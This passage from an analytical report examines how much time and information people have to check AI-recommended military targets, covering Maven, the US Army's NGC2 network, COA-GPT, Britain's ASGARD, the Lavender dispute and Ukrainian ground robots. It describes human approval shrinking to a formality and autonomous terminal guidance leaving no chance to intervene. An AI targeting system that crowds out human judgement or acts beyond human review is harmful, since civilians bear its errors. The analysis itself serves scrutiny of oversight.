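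The queue forms only on missions that involve firing. Testers at Fort Knox thought the vehicles could also carry food and ammunition, Tom's Hardware reports. A soldier supervising supply robots still has to handle breakdowns and lost links but doesn't have to approve shots, so the same driving software could support a much larger fleet.

The Pentagon hopes better control software will let one operator run more machines. In January 2026 it opened a competition, worth up to $100 million, for a system called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the software should let one operator direct a mixed fleet in plain language instead of menus. Evaluators are testing whether it reduces workload, and the Pentagon plans to publish results when the competition ends. Plain language could make it much quicker to send ten vehicles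 to a ridge, but it would save less time on approvals, where the soldier spends most of the 20 seconds looking and thinking.

Software could also shorten the queue by combining several images of the same vehicle into one alert, but if it wrongly combines images of two vehicles, the soldier may never learn about the second. It could put the most dangerous targets first, but the soldier would then depend on the software to rank them correctly.

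A commander could also assign a second soldier to approve shots. That would roughly double the number of decisions the unit can make, but it would use some of the labour saved by having the robots drive themselves. The two soldiers would also need to tell each other what they learn, such as that a friendly patrol is in the area. Staffs that approve lists of targets face a similar problem on a larger scale.

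Under pressure, a soldier may shorten the queue by spending less time checking each image. If that time drops from 20 seconds to 5, the soldier can handle 24 robots instead of 10, assuming that each robot drives for ten minutes between requests. A test that counted only how many robots one person could run would show an improvement, even though the robots are no more capable.

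## Targeting staffs that use AI

Like a soldier supervising several armed robots, an army headquarters that approves strikes faces a queue of decisions, but it has many more targets and a staff to share the work. Software now picks out possible targets, ranks them and passes requests for approval from one desk to the next. There is fairly good evidence that a headquarters with this software needs far fewer people. The claim that it cuts the process from hours to minutes or seconds comes almost entirely from officers and officials, who give no measurements. No one knows how often the people approving strikes catch the software's mistakes.

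The evidence consists of one interview study, one experiment in a video game, armies' and reporters' accounts of exercises, and disputed press reports about the war in Gaza.

### From a satellite image to a strike

Suppose a satellite image shows a long vehicle at the edge of a wood. Someone has to notice it, identify it as an enemy rocket launcher and determine its position. The staff then checks that it is a lawful target, weighs it against other targets, and finds a unit with a suitable weapon in range. A commander approves the strike, the unit fires, and analysts study new images to see whether the launcher is still there.

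A gunner can go through a similar sequence alone in a few seconds, but in a headquarters each step may belong to a different person, sometimes on a different computer system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the process without modern software as manual, inefficient and prone to error, from collecting data to granting permission.

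The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, mainly reduces the time staffs spend searching and passing messages. It gives artillery staffs direct access to satellite data, which they otherwise struggle to get, and highlights images for analysts to review. Once someone has chosen a target, Maven sends the request up the chain of command and on to the firing unit. It also maps friendly forces and stores damage assessments.

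Software speeds up the other steps less. It doesn't shorten a shell's flight, and finding out whether a family lives beside the launcher may require information that no database holds. Suppose a strike takes 90 minutes, with 50 spent on searching and messages, 20 on judging the target and 20 on positioning the weapon and firing. If software made the searching and messages instantaneous, the strike would still take 40 minutes. An official who says the process now takes seconds is probably talking about only the digital part.

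### Twenty people against two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that deploys to crises at short notice, developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Each began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so soldiers could quickly see whether a change had helped. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the exercises.

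Her best-known finding is that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

The hundredfold gain that Probasco reports for Maven is a reduction in the staff needed for targeting. Kahn and colleagues' paper on the West Point cadets cites her for the claim that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but she reports no such reduction in time. CSET (2024) summarised her result as the same efficiency with "two thousand fewer servicemembers". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) also describes it as a comparison of team sizes.

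The two readings have different consequences for oversight. If each target took an hour in 2003 and a team of 20 now handles the same number at the same speed, each still takes an hour. If the time per target had fallen a hundredfold, each would take 36 seconds, leaving almost no time for anyone to think.

The ratio is rough even as a measure of staff. The 20 people worked in the targeting cell, whereas the 2,000 seem to include people who supported a cell from outside it. The Iraq cell also worked in a real war, while the corps fired at practice targets. Probasco doesn't define the performance that the corps matched, which could mean targets per hour, time per target or accuracy. She considered it inappropriate to publish details of a system in military use. The corps's own deputy commander, Brig Gen John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

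A smaller staff would be useful even if it were no faster, because headquarters are targets and a small one is easier to hide. But it also has fewer people who might notice mistakes. A staff of 2,000 has more chances to spot that a building is a school, but also more handovers in which that information can be lost. Nobody has published error rates that would show which effect is larger.

Probasco does report one case in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. That is calibrated trust in practice, though the circumstances were favourable because the developers were available and a decline across many images is easier to notice than one wrong label on an important image.

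### The Army's new command network

The US Army is now building a much broader system, Next Generation Command and Control. It replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data, and adds radios, computers and applications, some of which use AI. The 4th Infantry Division tried it at Fort Irwin from 17 to 29 July 2026, during Project Convergence Capstone 6. The exercise had over 9,700 participants, according to *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026).

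*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes how the division practised fire missions on the network in May. A forward observer, a soldier who watches for targets near the front, uses a handheld device that sends data to the division's main system. Algorithms there pass the data to a shared map and the artillery software. A fire support officer then sends the mission to the guns and can track it until it ends.

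One of the Army's goals for the May exercise was to shorten the average time from sensor to decision, but Bailey and Walker give no figure before or after. Borgeson (2026) reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that the Army had more than 100 assessors on the ground in July, but the published accounts again contain no decision times. In *Army leaders* (2026), a press release issued two days after the exercise, the U.S. Army announced that the network was ready to spread to more units and had been shown to shorten the path from target to strike.

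The most specific claim about time is an earlier one from Maj Walt Ange, who ran the division's cell for coordinating aircraft and artillery. He told The Washington Times (2025), "We've gone from minutes to, right now, seconds." The same article reported that the new artillery software couldn't yet calculate every mission the division required. If soldiers have to calculate a shot some other way, getting the request to the guns in seconds is of little use.

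The design of the July exercise would have made any time saving hard to measure. The Army allowed more "free play" than in earlier, tightly controlled experiments, which was a sensible way to test whether the network could cope with something closer to combat. To show that the network sped up decisions, the Army would also have needed a similar division fighting the same battle with the old equipment.

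DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), based on four days of observation and conversations with dozens of soldiers, reports that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often, and some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. But they found the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications useful.

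The division's commander, Maj Gen Patrick Ellis, valued the shared map most. In Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), he said that seeing where his soldiers were, and "where we perceived the enemy to be", let the division fire and move faster. Because the map shows where the division believes the enemy is, an observer who reports a friendly vehicle as hostile can spread the mistake through the division in seconds.

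### Plans from COA-GPT

COA-GPT, a tool from the US Army Research Laboratory, is meant to help headquarters plan operations. It uses a large language model to draft courses of action, which are alternative plans for carrying out a mission. A user enters the objective, the terrain and the positions of both sides, and the model also receives excerpts from Army doctrine. Each plan gives every friendly unit one order. The user then picks a plan and asks for changes in ordinary language.

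Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the strategy video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective. A plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated across a bridge.

The tool produced its first plans within seconds, and Goecks and Waytowich say a user could settle on a final one in a few minutes. They don't report how long a human staff would take to plan the same mission.

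After feedback from people, the best version scored 3.4% less on average than a human expert, but its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods in the comparison. The human expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy ones. The score also rewards crossing bridges, so a small difference in score can accompany a larger difference in casualties.

The comparison also put COA-GPT at a disadvantage. The expert controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, while COA-GPT issued its orders once, at the start, and couldn't change them. The experiment therefore compared live control with a fixed plan, rather than two plans. A fairer test would have made the expert write down one order per unit before the battle and not intervene after that.

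Goecks and Waytowich helped the tool by giving every plan the same two rounds of feedback. They told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, then to assign only the scout to one bridge and split most of the other units into two groups to attack the artillery. These are substantial tactical ideas, so people and the model made the best-scoring plan together.

The sample was also effectively smaller than the 50 battles run for each version of the tool, because these were five plans repeated ten times each in a game with little randomness. The enemy mostly held fixed positions or flew a set patrol. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is old by 2026 standards, so a newer model might well plan better.

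The laboratory took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says it could compress planning "from days or hours to seconds" and describes a new way for leaders to show what they want by drawing on a shared map. The speed claim is the laboratory's own, published during the exercise without results on speed or quality.

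Col Ryan Bell, who had recently used language models in the field, was less impressed with them as planners. His brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which practised the robot-led breach at Fort Polk in April 2026, had given each staff section its own AI assistant but chose not to use the assistants to develop courses of action. "Large language models don’t really understand three-dimensional space," Bell said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). He thought a skilled staff should develop the plans, though AI could help test them.

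Bell was describing his brigade's experience with its own tools, which doesn't prove that every model has this weakness. But the published test of COA-GPT can't refute his objection, because it described the terrain as a river, four bridges and some coordinates, with no hills to hide behind.

### Project ASGARD

British officials make similar claims about the speed of Project ASGARD, a targeting network that the British Army tried in Estonia in May 2025. In a July 2025 press release from the UK Ministry of Defence, *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, the head of the Army, Gen Sir Roly Walker, said, "What took hours, now takes minutes." In *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*, a senior officer told Rozouvan that the "digital targeting chain" had gone from hours or even days to seconds or minutes. Soldier (2026),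 the Army's magazine, reported that ASGARD can turn days of headquarters work into hours.

All three could be true, since a message can cross a network in seconds while the staff work around it takes hours. But the sources don't give a measured average, the number of trials or the starting point for the timing. They show what the Army believes it has achieved, and perhaps the impression it wants to give.

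It is also unclear when the human decides. Rozouvan reports that AI identifies and ranks targets and suggests weapons before anyone makes a decision. Calibre Defence describes a commander using one application to choose what to attack and how, and another application then handling the legal review, the estimate of civilian harm and the choice of weapon. A commander who decides last can see the results of those checks, but receives a nearly complete strike plan that needs only approval. If the commander decides earlier, a later check can still stop the strike, but only if someone is willing to reopen the commander's decision.

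In the magazine's example, ASGARD lets an intelligence analyst reduce 1,000 images of important enemy targets to "the 20 that matter". Suppose that 25 of the images matter and the software returns 15 of them, along with five that don't. A careful analyst can reject the five wrong ones but won't see the ten that matter among the 980 images the software left out. To find them, someone would have to sample those 980 as well.

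People can't go back to looking at everything. In an exercise beneath Charing Cross station in London in 2026, up to 500 staff handled more than ten terabytes of data a day, according to the British Army's *Deep Underground*. That is at least 20 gigabytes per person. Resilience Media reports that ASGARD keeps a "human in the loop", and this may well be true of each strike, but software still has to select what most of those people look at.

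### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. Whether people could give each of these any real thought depends on how many reviewers there are:

time per recommendation = reviewers × time available ÷ recommendations

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations in an hour, assuming that the reviewers do nothing else.

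| Reviewers | Time for each, one reviewer per target | Time for each, if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 72 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 500 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

If a cell of 20 handled all thousand targets, each person would have 72 seconds per target, without breaks. The Army's goal is less extreme if many headquarters share the decisions. Even then, using software both to shrink the staff and to increase the number of targets would reduce the time for each decision in two ways.

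Many decisions will also be easy. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 recommendations are obviously unsuitable and take 10 seconds each to dismiss. That uses 150 of the 1,200 minutes that 20 people have in an hour, and leaves 10.5 minutes for each of the other 100. Sorting quickly and then examining the rest carefully is reasonable, especially since a hasty approval may kill civilians, which is worse than letting an enemy escape through a hasty dismissal.

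Usually, not all 20 people in a cell have the authority to approve a strike. If one commander has to approve the remaining 100 targets within the hour, the commander has an average of 36 seconds for each, however long the staff spent on it. In that time, the commander is mostly judging whether the staff can be trusted. That may be sensible with a good staff, but it makes the approval a weak check on anything the staff has missed.

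Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to if both rely on the same information. If each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong recommendations, two will catch three-quarters. But if a recommendation is wrong because of a misleading image or an outdated address, the second reviewer may well miss the same error. Each reviewer would also have half as much time per recommendation unless the headquarters added staff. A second reviewer with a different source of information, such as recent drone video, would be a much stronger check.

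### Lavender and the seconds per name

The best-known dispute about how long people have to review targets recommended by AI concerns the war in Gaza. Israel used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to early reporting, people had only seconds to decide whether to strike each potential target Lavender produced, which would have made mistakes more likely.

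Kahn and colleagues write that this account "was likely incorrect". Citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement. They make the correction in a footnote, rely on that one report, and set the wider controversy aside. Their correction is enough to stop treating the claim that reviewers had only seconds as an established fact, but it doesn't show how long they actually had.

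The two accounts imply that different people were responsible for the errors. If approvers had only seconds, the review was inadequate, and a longer one might have caught more errors. But if commanders chose to accept low confidence, they accepted many of the errors in advance, and a reviewer who followed the rules could still have approved a strike on the wrong person.

Both could also be true at once, because a lower threshold produces more names. As an example with invented numbers, suppose five reviewers each work an eight-hour shift, which gives them 2,400 minutes in total.

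| Threshold | Names | Wrong names | Time per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 20 (10%) | 12 minutes |
| Loose | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 2.4 minutes |

With a looser threshold, the reviewers have more than twelve times as many mistakes to find and a fifth of the time to examine each name. At 20 seconds per name, they would review all 1,000 in 333 minutes of combined work, or just over an hour each. If reviewers really did take only seconds, it is therefore unclear whether they lacked time or saw no need to do more than the checks their commanders had told them to make.

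More time wouldn't help much if the reviewers had nothing new to look at. A person who reads the same database entry for 12 minutes instead of 20 seconds still can't tell whether it is out of date. The Patriot crews had a similar problem, with one source of information and no independent way to test it. So the length of the review, which has received most of the attention, may matter less than the error rate at the chosen threshold and the evidence reviewers could consult. The correction that Kahn and colleagues cite doesn't establish either of these for Lavender.

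### Maven in the war with Iran

US forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, a major campaign fought mostly from the air. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reporting, write that US Central Command used it extensively and that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They consider such systems a key reason the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time. CSET also cites media reports that Maven helped sustain the pace of targeting.

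Adm Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, wrote on 11 March that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. His statement is consistent with a person approving every strike, but he didn't say how many strikes each person approved, how many recommendations they rejected, or how often they were wrong. The reports give reasonable evidence that Maven increased the pace of targeting, but they don't show whether its users, or the people checking their work, made fewer mistakes than a slower staff would have.

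### More time to think, or more targets

Faster software can give commanders more time for judgement, as armies often argue, but only if they don't use the time saved to work on more targets. Suppose a small team on an eight-hour (480-minute) shift spends 60 minutes preparing each target and 20 minutes judging it, and software then cuts the preparation to 4 minutes.

| How the team uses the software | Targets per shift | Judgement per target |
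|---|---|---|
| No software | 6 | 20 minutes |
| Same number of targets | 6 | 76 minutes |
| Same time for judgement | 20 | 20 minutes |
| As many targets as possible | 60 | 4 minutes |

The software is the same in the last three rows, and the commander decides whether the time for judgement is nearly four times as long or a fifth as long.

Bell's brigade is the best published example of a staff that used the time it saved with AI to think. It could send out a warning order, which tells units to start preparing, less than half an hour after receiving its own orders from division. It then spent more time war-gaming its plan. Bell said that in a defensive battle, battalions had their orders done 72 hours ahead, whereas orders usually come out at about the time enemy scouts arrive. The battalions rehearsed, built every planned obstacle and added more. These are the commander's own figures from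 one exercise.

The same brigade's intelligence section received over 25,000 reports of sightings in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds, and processed all of them with AI. No small staff could have read each one carefully, so the section depended on software to pick out the reports worth reading, while software gave staff elsewhere in the headquarters more time to plan. Bell said this helped the brigade respond faster than its opponent, but he didn't say how many important reports the software had overlooked.

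The stated aims for targeting tend to be about doing more. The US Army says its new network lets soldiers attack more targets in less time, and Walker says ASGARD helps to double the British Army's lethality. Probasco describes a goal of a thousand decisions an hour. None of these goals includes a minimum time for judging a target.

There is still a serious argument for speed. Ian Blair, a technical adviser to ASGARD, told Soldier magazine that if an enemy needs five minutes to find and kill British troops, the troops have to do the same to the enemy in four. Software that prepares the strike in one minute instead of three leaves three of those four minutes for judgement instead of one. And if 60 armoured vehicles are attacking, a staff that carefully considers only six of them may lose the battle.

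This argument applies much more to rocket launchers and advancing tanks than to a building that will still be there tomorrow. A headquarters could set a minimum review time for fixed targets and reserve the fastest approvals for threats that are about to fire or move. It could also test its reviewers by adding false targets, such as a friendly column marked as hostile, and counting how many they approve as the flow of recommendations increases. The simulation team at Project Convergence could have run this test, since it already fed invented friendly and enemy forces into the network.

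## Ground robots in Ukraine

The US Army's robot units have fought only in exercises, but Ukrainian units send ground robots under fire every day. In August 2026 they logged more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions. Most of these vehicles have little or no autonomy, and soldiers drive them over a data link. The war therefore provides far more evidence about remote operation than about machines that choose their own actions.

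Much of this evidence is official Ukrainian military statistics or Ukrainian officers' accounts of their own successes, and reporters can rarely check it. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of units with and without robots.

### What the missions consist of

Ukraine's Defence Ministry defines a typical ground-robot system as a vehicle, a control station, a signal relay and communications equipment, according to Focus' *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Some robots carry ammunition, food or wounded soldiers. Others lay or clear mines, fire machine guns or grenades, or drive into a position and explode. Soldiers operate the armed ones remotely from cover, and infantry moves in once the robots have suppressed the enemy, according to the Ukrainian Land Forces' *Unmanned and Robotic Systems*.

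Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published monthly mission totals from DELTA, the military's battle-management software, in *Robots at work* (2026). Two news reports based on ministry data, *Defence Forces expand use of UGVs* (2026) and *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026), report the number of units using robots.

| Month | Missions | Units using robots | Missions per unit |
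|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 2,900 | 67 | 43 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |

Ground robot missions nearly doubled between January and May, although the average unit carried out slightly fewer. The total rose because more units were counted, some of which may already have been using robots without logging their missions. Units have an incentive to log missions because verified ones earn points that can be exchanged for drones and other equipment. Eighty-two units joined this scheme within two weeks in December 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*.

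The official totals also seem to conflict. In late August the president's office claimed over 66,000 missions for the year, and days later the ministry gave about 112,000. Channel 24's *Эволюция войны* (2026) attributes the gap to DELTA's broader coverage and a late batch of August data. A simpler explanation is that the president's office may have used a half-year total, since the monthly figures for January to June add up to 66,294.

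President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April that drones and robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times in three months. That figure is the number of missions, and most ground-robot missions carry cargo. Kohanets's *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* gives the corps's own figures for its first year near the eastern town of Lyman. The corps carried out over 18,000 missions, moved 4,500 tons and evacuated more than 600 wounded, or about 250 kg per mission and one wounded soldier for every 30 missions. A supply run by robot may spare a soldier a dangerous trip, but not every such trip would have killed the soldier.

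### The attack near Lyptsi

The best-documented early assault took place in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. On 20 December, a spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard announced that the brigade had attacked Russian positions with machines instead of infantry. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* relayed the claim and noted that the spokesman did not give the date of the attack or identify the positions destroyed.

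The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), based on interviews with the unit's officers, gives the fullest account of the assault. The brigade commander asked his units whether they could organise an all-drone assault within a week. The units planned routes, checkpoints and radio channels, rehearsed three times, and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the assault. One officer who advised on the plan expected it to fail.

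| Machine | Task |
|---|---|
| Surveillance drones | Show operators the battlefield |
| Ground robots with machine guns | Approach and fire on Russian positions |
| Exploding ground robots | Drive into positions and detonate |
| First-person-view (FPV) drones, flown by watching their cameras | Attack from the air, one of them with an assault rifle |
| Large multi-rotor drones | Drop munitions |

Each machine had its own operator. The operators sat in different places and followed the battle on a shared video feed. The same officer said that fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, and that they launched about 30 drones. That is up to three people per machine, similar to the US Army's robot units, but the ratio is uncertain because the article also mentions dozens of surveillance drones and the brigade never published an exact number.

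The assault lasted one or two hours. The brigade's officers say in *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, that the Russians attacked the ground robots with mortars and drones but destroyed none of them. Two robots got stuck in mud, an exploding robot on the way to its target and a gun robot on the way back. The planners had defined success as every drone reaching its target and completing its task, so the attack fell slightly short of their own standard.

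The operation still seems to have achieved its purpose. The officers say the machines destroyed shelters and obstacles, and that intercepted radio traffic showed panic among the Russian troops. Infantry then moved in and secured the position, which Ukraine still held when The Counteroffensive published its account in February 2025.

Surprise probably helped a lot, since the Russians were used to attacks from the air but not to ground robots arriving at the same time. The officers also concluded that they needed to coordinate the ground and air teams better and manage the drones' communications better. All of this comes from the brigade, which has published no count of Russian casualties, and there is no similar infantry attack to compare it with.

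### Prisoners and a robot on guard

In July 2025 the Third Separate Assault Brigade claimed to have taken a position and prisoners in the Kharkiv region without infantry. According to the CNN report *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026), two Russians surrendered to ground robots and drones whose pilot was miles away. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the brigade's strike-robot unit, NC13, told CNN that nobody fired a shot. He also claimed that this was the first such operation, which the report describes as hard to corroborate.

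On 13 April 2026 the president's office announced that machines alone had captured a Russian position, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots* (2026). Fakti.bg's *More, faster, more deadly!* (2026) attributes that capture to the same brigade and region as the July 2025 operation, so the office may have been describing that earlier operation. Counting repeat announcements as separate victories would exaggerate how often robots take ground alone.

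In late 2025 the brigade said that one robot with a heavy machine gun had held a position for 45 days without infantry. Its operators controlled it from a shelter, according to *Our terminator* (2025) by ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news service. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports that it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times over the mission. It is unclear from either account whether the robot left the position each time and, if it did, what kept Russian troops from taking the position.

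Kirichenko concludes that land drones cannot replace infantry. Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared using them alone to using tanks without infantry. A robot armed with a machine gun can stop people from crossing a field but can't search a cellar.

### Operation Vivaldi

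Ukraine's largest use of ground robots so far came in Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps's offensive near Lyman. It began in May 2026, but the corps did not disclose it until September, according to Charter97's *Десант роботов, «троянские» БТР и паника в российских тылах* (2026). The corps announced four stages.

| Announced in 2026 | Total area claimed so far |
|---|---|
| 15 September | 85 km² |
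| 20 September | 125 km² |
| 28 September | 176 km² |
| 14 October | 277 km² |

These totals include land that Russia had never fully occupied. In the first stage, Ukrainian forces cleared small groups of Russian infiltrators from about 75 km² and retook only 10 km² of occupied land, according to Vilne Radio's *Ударні НРК замінили близько 6 тисяч піхотинців* (2026). ISW provides some independent support for the advance. Two weeks before the first announcement, it judged in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* that its own maps probably understated Ukrainian gains near Lyman.

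Brig Gen Andriy Biletsky, who commands the corps, said drones and ground robots always moved ahead of the infantry. Some robots fired a pair of grenade launchers at a Russian position, then drove into it and exploded. Soldiers also packed old armoured personnel carriers with explosives and drove them remotely. According to Charter97, the Russians held their fire because they mistook the carriers for reinforcements, a serious identification error that people made without using software.

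Heavy bomber drones carried other robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines to attack command posts, vehicles and, according to Ryan, the centres from which Russian pilots flew their drones. NC13 calls this tactic Gryphon. Lisunova writes in an opinion piece, *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive*, that NC13 first used it in January 2026 and has since completed over 100 successful operations. Flying a robot over the front avoids the most dangerous part of the drive, where a mine or an FPV drone could destroy it.

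The robots again mainly carried cargo. By 21 September the corps had counted over 15,700 successful missions and about 3,300 tons delivered, an average of 210 kg per mission, Dnes.bg reported in *Бойни роботи на повече от 10 км зад руските линии*. The article doesn't include the number of failed missions. Zinkevych said robots handled about 80% of the supplies and 90% of the evacuations of wounded soldiers during the operation.

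He also claimed that strike robots had replaced about 6,000 infantry over nine months, but didn't explain how he calculated this. If he added up the soldiers each mission would otherwise have needed, he may have counted the same soldier many times. The figure would then be a useful measure of exposure to danger, but it wouldn't mean that Ukraine needed 6,000 fewer soldiers.

The robots' contribution to the success is hard to separate from other factors. The corps had also reorganised its command, struck Russian fuel pipelines and depots, and used ground-based radio beacons to guide its drones through heavy GPS jamming. According to Biletsky, a deception team convinced the Russians that the main attack would come elsewhere, and they wasted their reserves there. A Russian war correspondent blamed the Ukrainian success on false Russian reports about which villages Russia held. These advantages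 might have let the attack succeed with far fewer robots.

### Where a person last decides

Accounts of the war often call all these machines autonomous, but they leave people with very different decisions.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | A person's last decision |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | Obeys commands to steer, fire or explode | At the target, watching live video |
| Autonomous driving | Finds its own way along a route or to a destination | For movement, when setting the route; for firing, at the target if the weapon is still under remote control |
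| Autonomous final guidance of a flying drone | Follows the image of a chosen target and steers into it | When choosing the target, or later if the link still allows an abort |

At Lyptsi, operators controlled the robots remotely throughout. In Vivaldi, they did so from tens of kilometres behind the front, according to Fakti.bg. Some reports are less clear about how robots were controlled. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) describes a drone delivering a robot with an anti-tank mine behind Russian lines in August 2026. It says the robot then continued its mission "independently", which could mean that it drove itself or only that it no longer needed the drone.

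Autonomous driving would change little about the decision to kill if a soldier still fired the robot's gun, but it could change it far more if the robot itself were the explosive. If the software drives the robot to a set of coordinates and detonates it on arrival, the operator makes the last decision when sending it, perhaps an hour earlier, and soldiers or civilians may have moved before it explodes.

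Final guidance moves the last human decision seconds earlier. Suppose a pilot selects a vehicle 500 m from a drone flying at 25 m/s. The drone arrives 20 seconds later. While the link works, the pilot is on the loop and can turn the drone away. If jamming cuts the link after 5 seconds, nobody can intervene for the remaining 15, even if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance. The two Russians who surrendered in July 2025 depended on an operator who could see them and hold fire.

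### When the link drops

Jamming is worst for a flying drone just as it attacks. If the pilot's antenna is 10 km away and a jammer of the same power is 500 m away, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's, because signal strength in open air falls with the square of the distance. Diving towards the ground can also put trees or a hill between the drone and the pilot's antenna. With final guidance, the drone can finish the attack without the pilot, so jamming encourages armies to let it do so.

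When ground robots lose the signal, they stop and wait for it to return, whereas aerial drones crash, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys ground kamikaze drones in combat for first time near Lyman*. Stopping harms nobody nearby, but it makes the robot an easy target. Any wounded soldier on board has to wait too, usually without armour.

Low speed also makes remote driving practical. With a half-second video delay, a robot moving at 2 m/s has travelled 1 m since the frame on the driver's screen was captured, while a drone at 25 m/s has travelled 12.5 m. Software that replaced the drivers would have to recognise mud like that at Lyptsi.

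Ukraine can also protect the link between a robot and its operator instead of removing the need for it. Xen and Creedican's *We've Seen Autonomous Warfare and We're in Trouble* lists options including direct radio, relays, satellites, mobile-phone networks and fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't block. These let a person keep control for longer, although each can fail in its own way.

Military analyst Michael Kofman estimated in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that 99% of systems in Ukraine, including flying drones, are "at best semi-autonomous" and usually remotely operated. He considers the Starlink satellite network essential because other links are much more expensive. In autumn 2026, a speed limit on Starshield, the government version of Starlink, made connections unstable, and units lost long-range strike drones in flight. Ground robots are far too slow to reach the limit of about 100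 mph, but a wider cutoff could stop many of them at once.

Attacks on operators add to the pressure for autonomy. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week to an elite Russian drone unit, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants drones to be fully autonomous. Remote operation would keep people in control but make the communications link even more important. The Cipher Brief warns that the number and speed of targets can make human approval a formality.

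### The people behind each robot

A driver looking through a low camera may see little beyond the next bush, so a second operator flies a drone overhead to show the wider scene, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). The observer can warn the driver about a crater or a Russian drone, and a commander chooses the route and decides whether to continue. Mechanics prepare the vehicle, and signallers maintain the link. After one attack without infantry in 2026, the brigade's parent corps acknowledged that dozens of such people had taken part in the operation shown in the footage, according to Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces*.

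Much of the delay is driving time. According to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, one unit used a single Termit robot for 18 supply trips in a month, which took 88.5 hours of driving, or almost five hours per trip. If that were typical, August's 25,143 missions would have taken about 124,000 hours of driving, the work of some 500 people driving eight hours a day without a day off. Most of the missions would also have needed an observer.

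Autonomous driving could help most here, and it wouldn't require a machine to decide whom to attack. Even a robot that drove itself only along the safer half of the route could free its driver for more than two hours. The driver could use that time to operate a second robot, within the usual limits on how many robots one person can control.

Other delays would remain. The Lyptsi attack took days to plan, and the robots had to be in place two days before it. In any mission, the observer has to spot a danger and explain it to a driver who is seeing a different view, so a shared video feed can save seconds. If the robot gets stuck, the team has to free it remotely, send another machine or risk a person's life to recover it.

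### Missing losses

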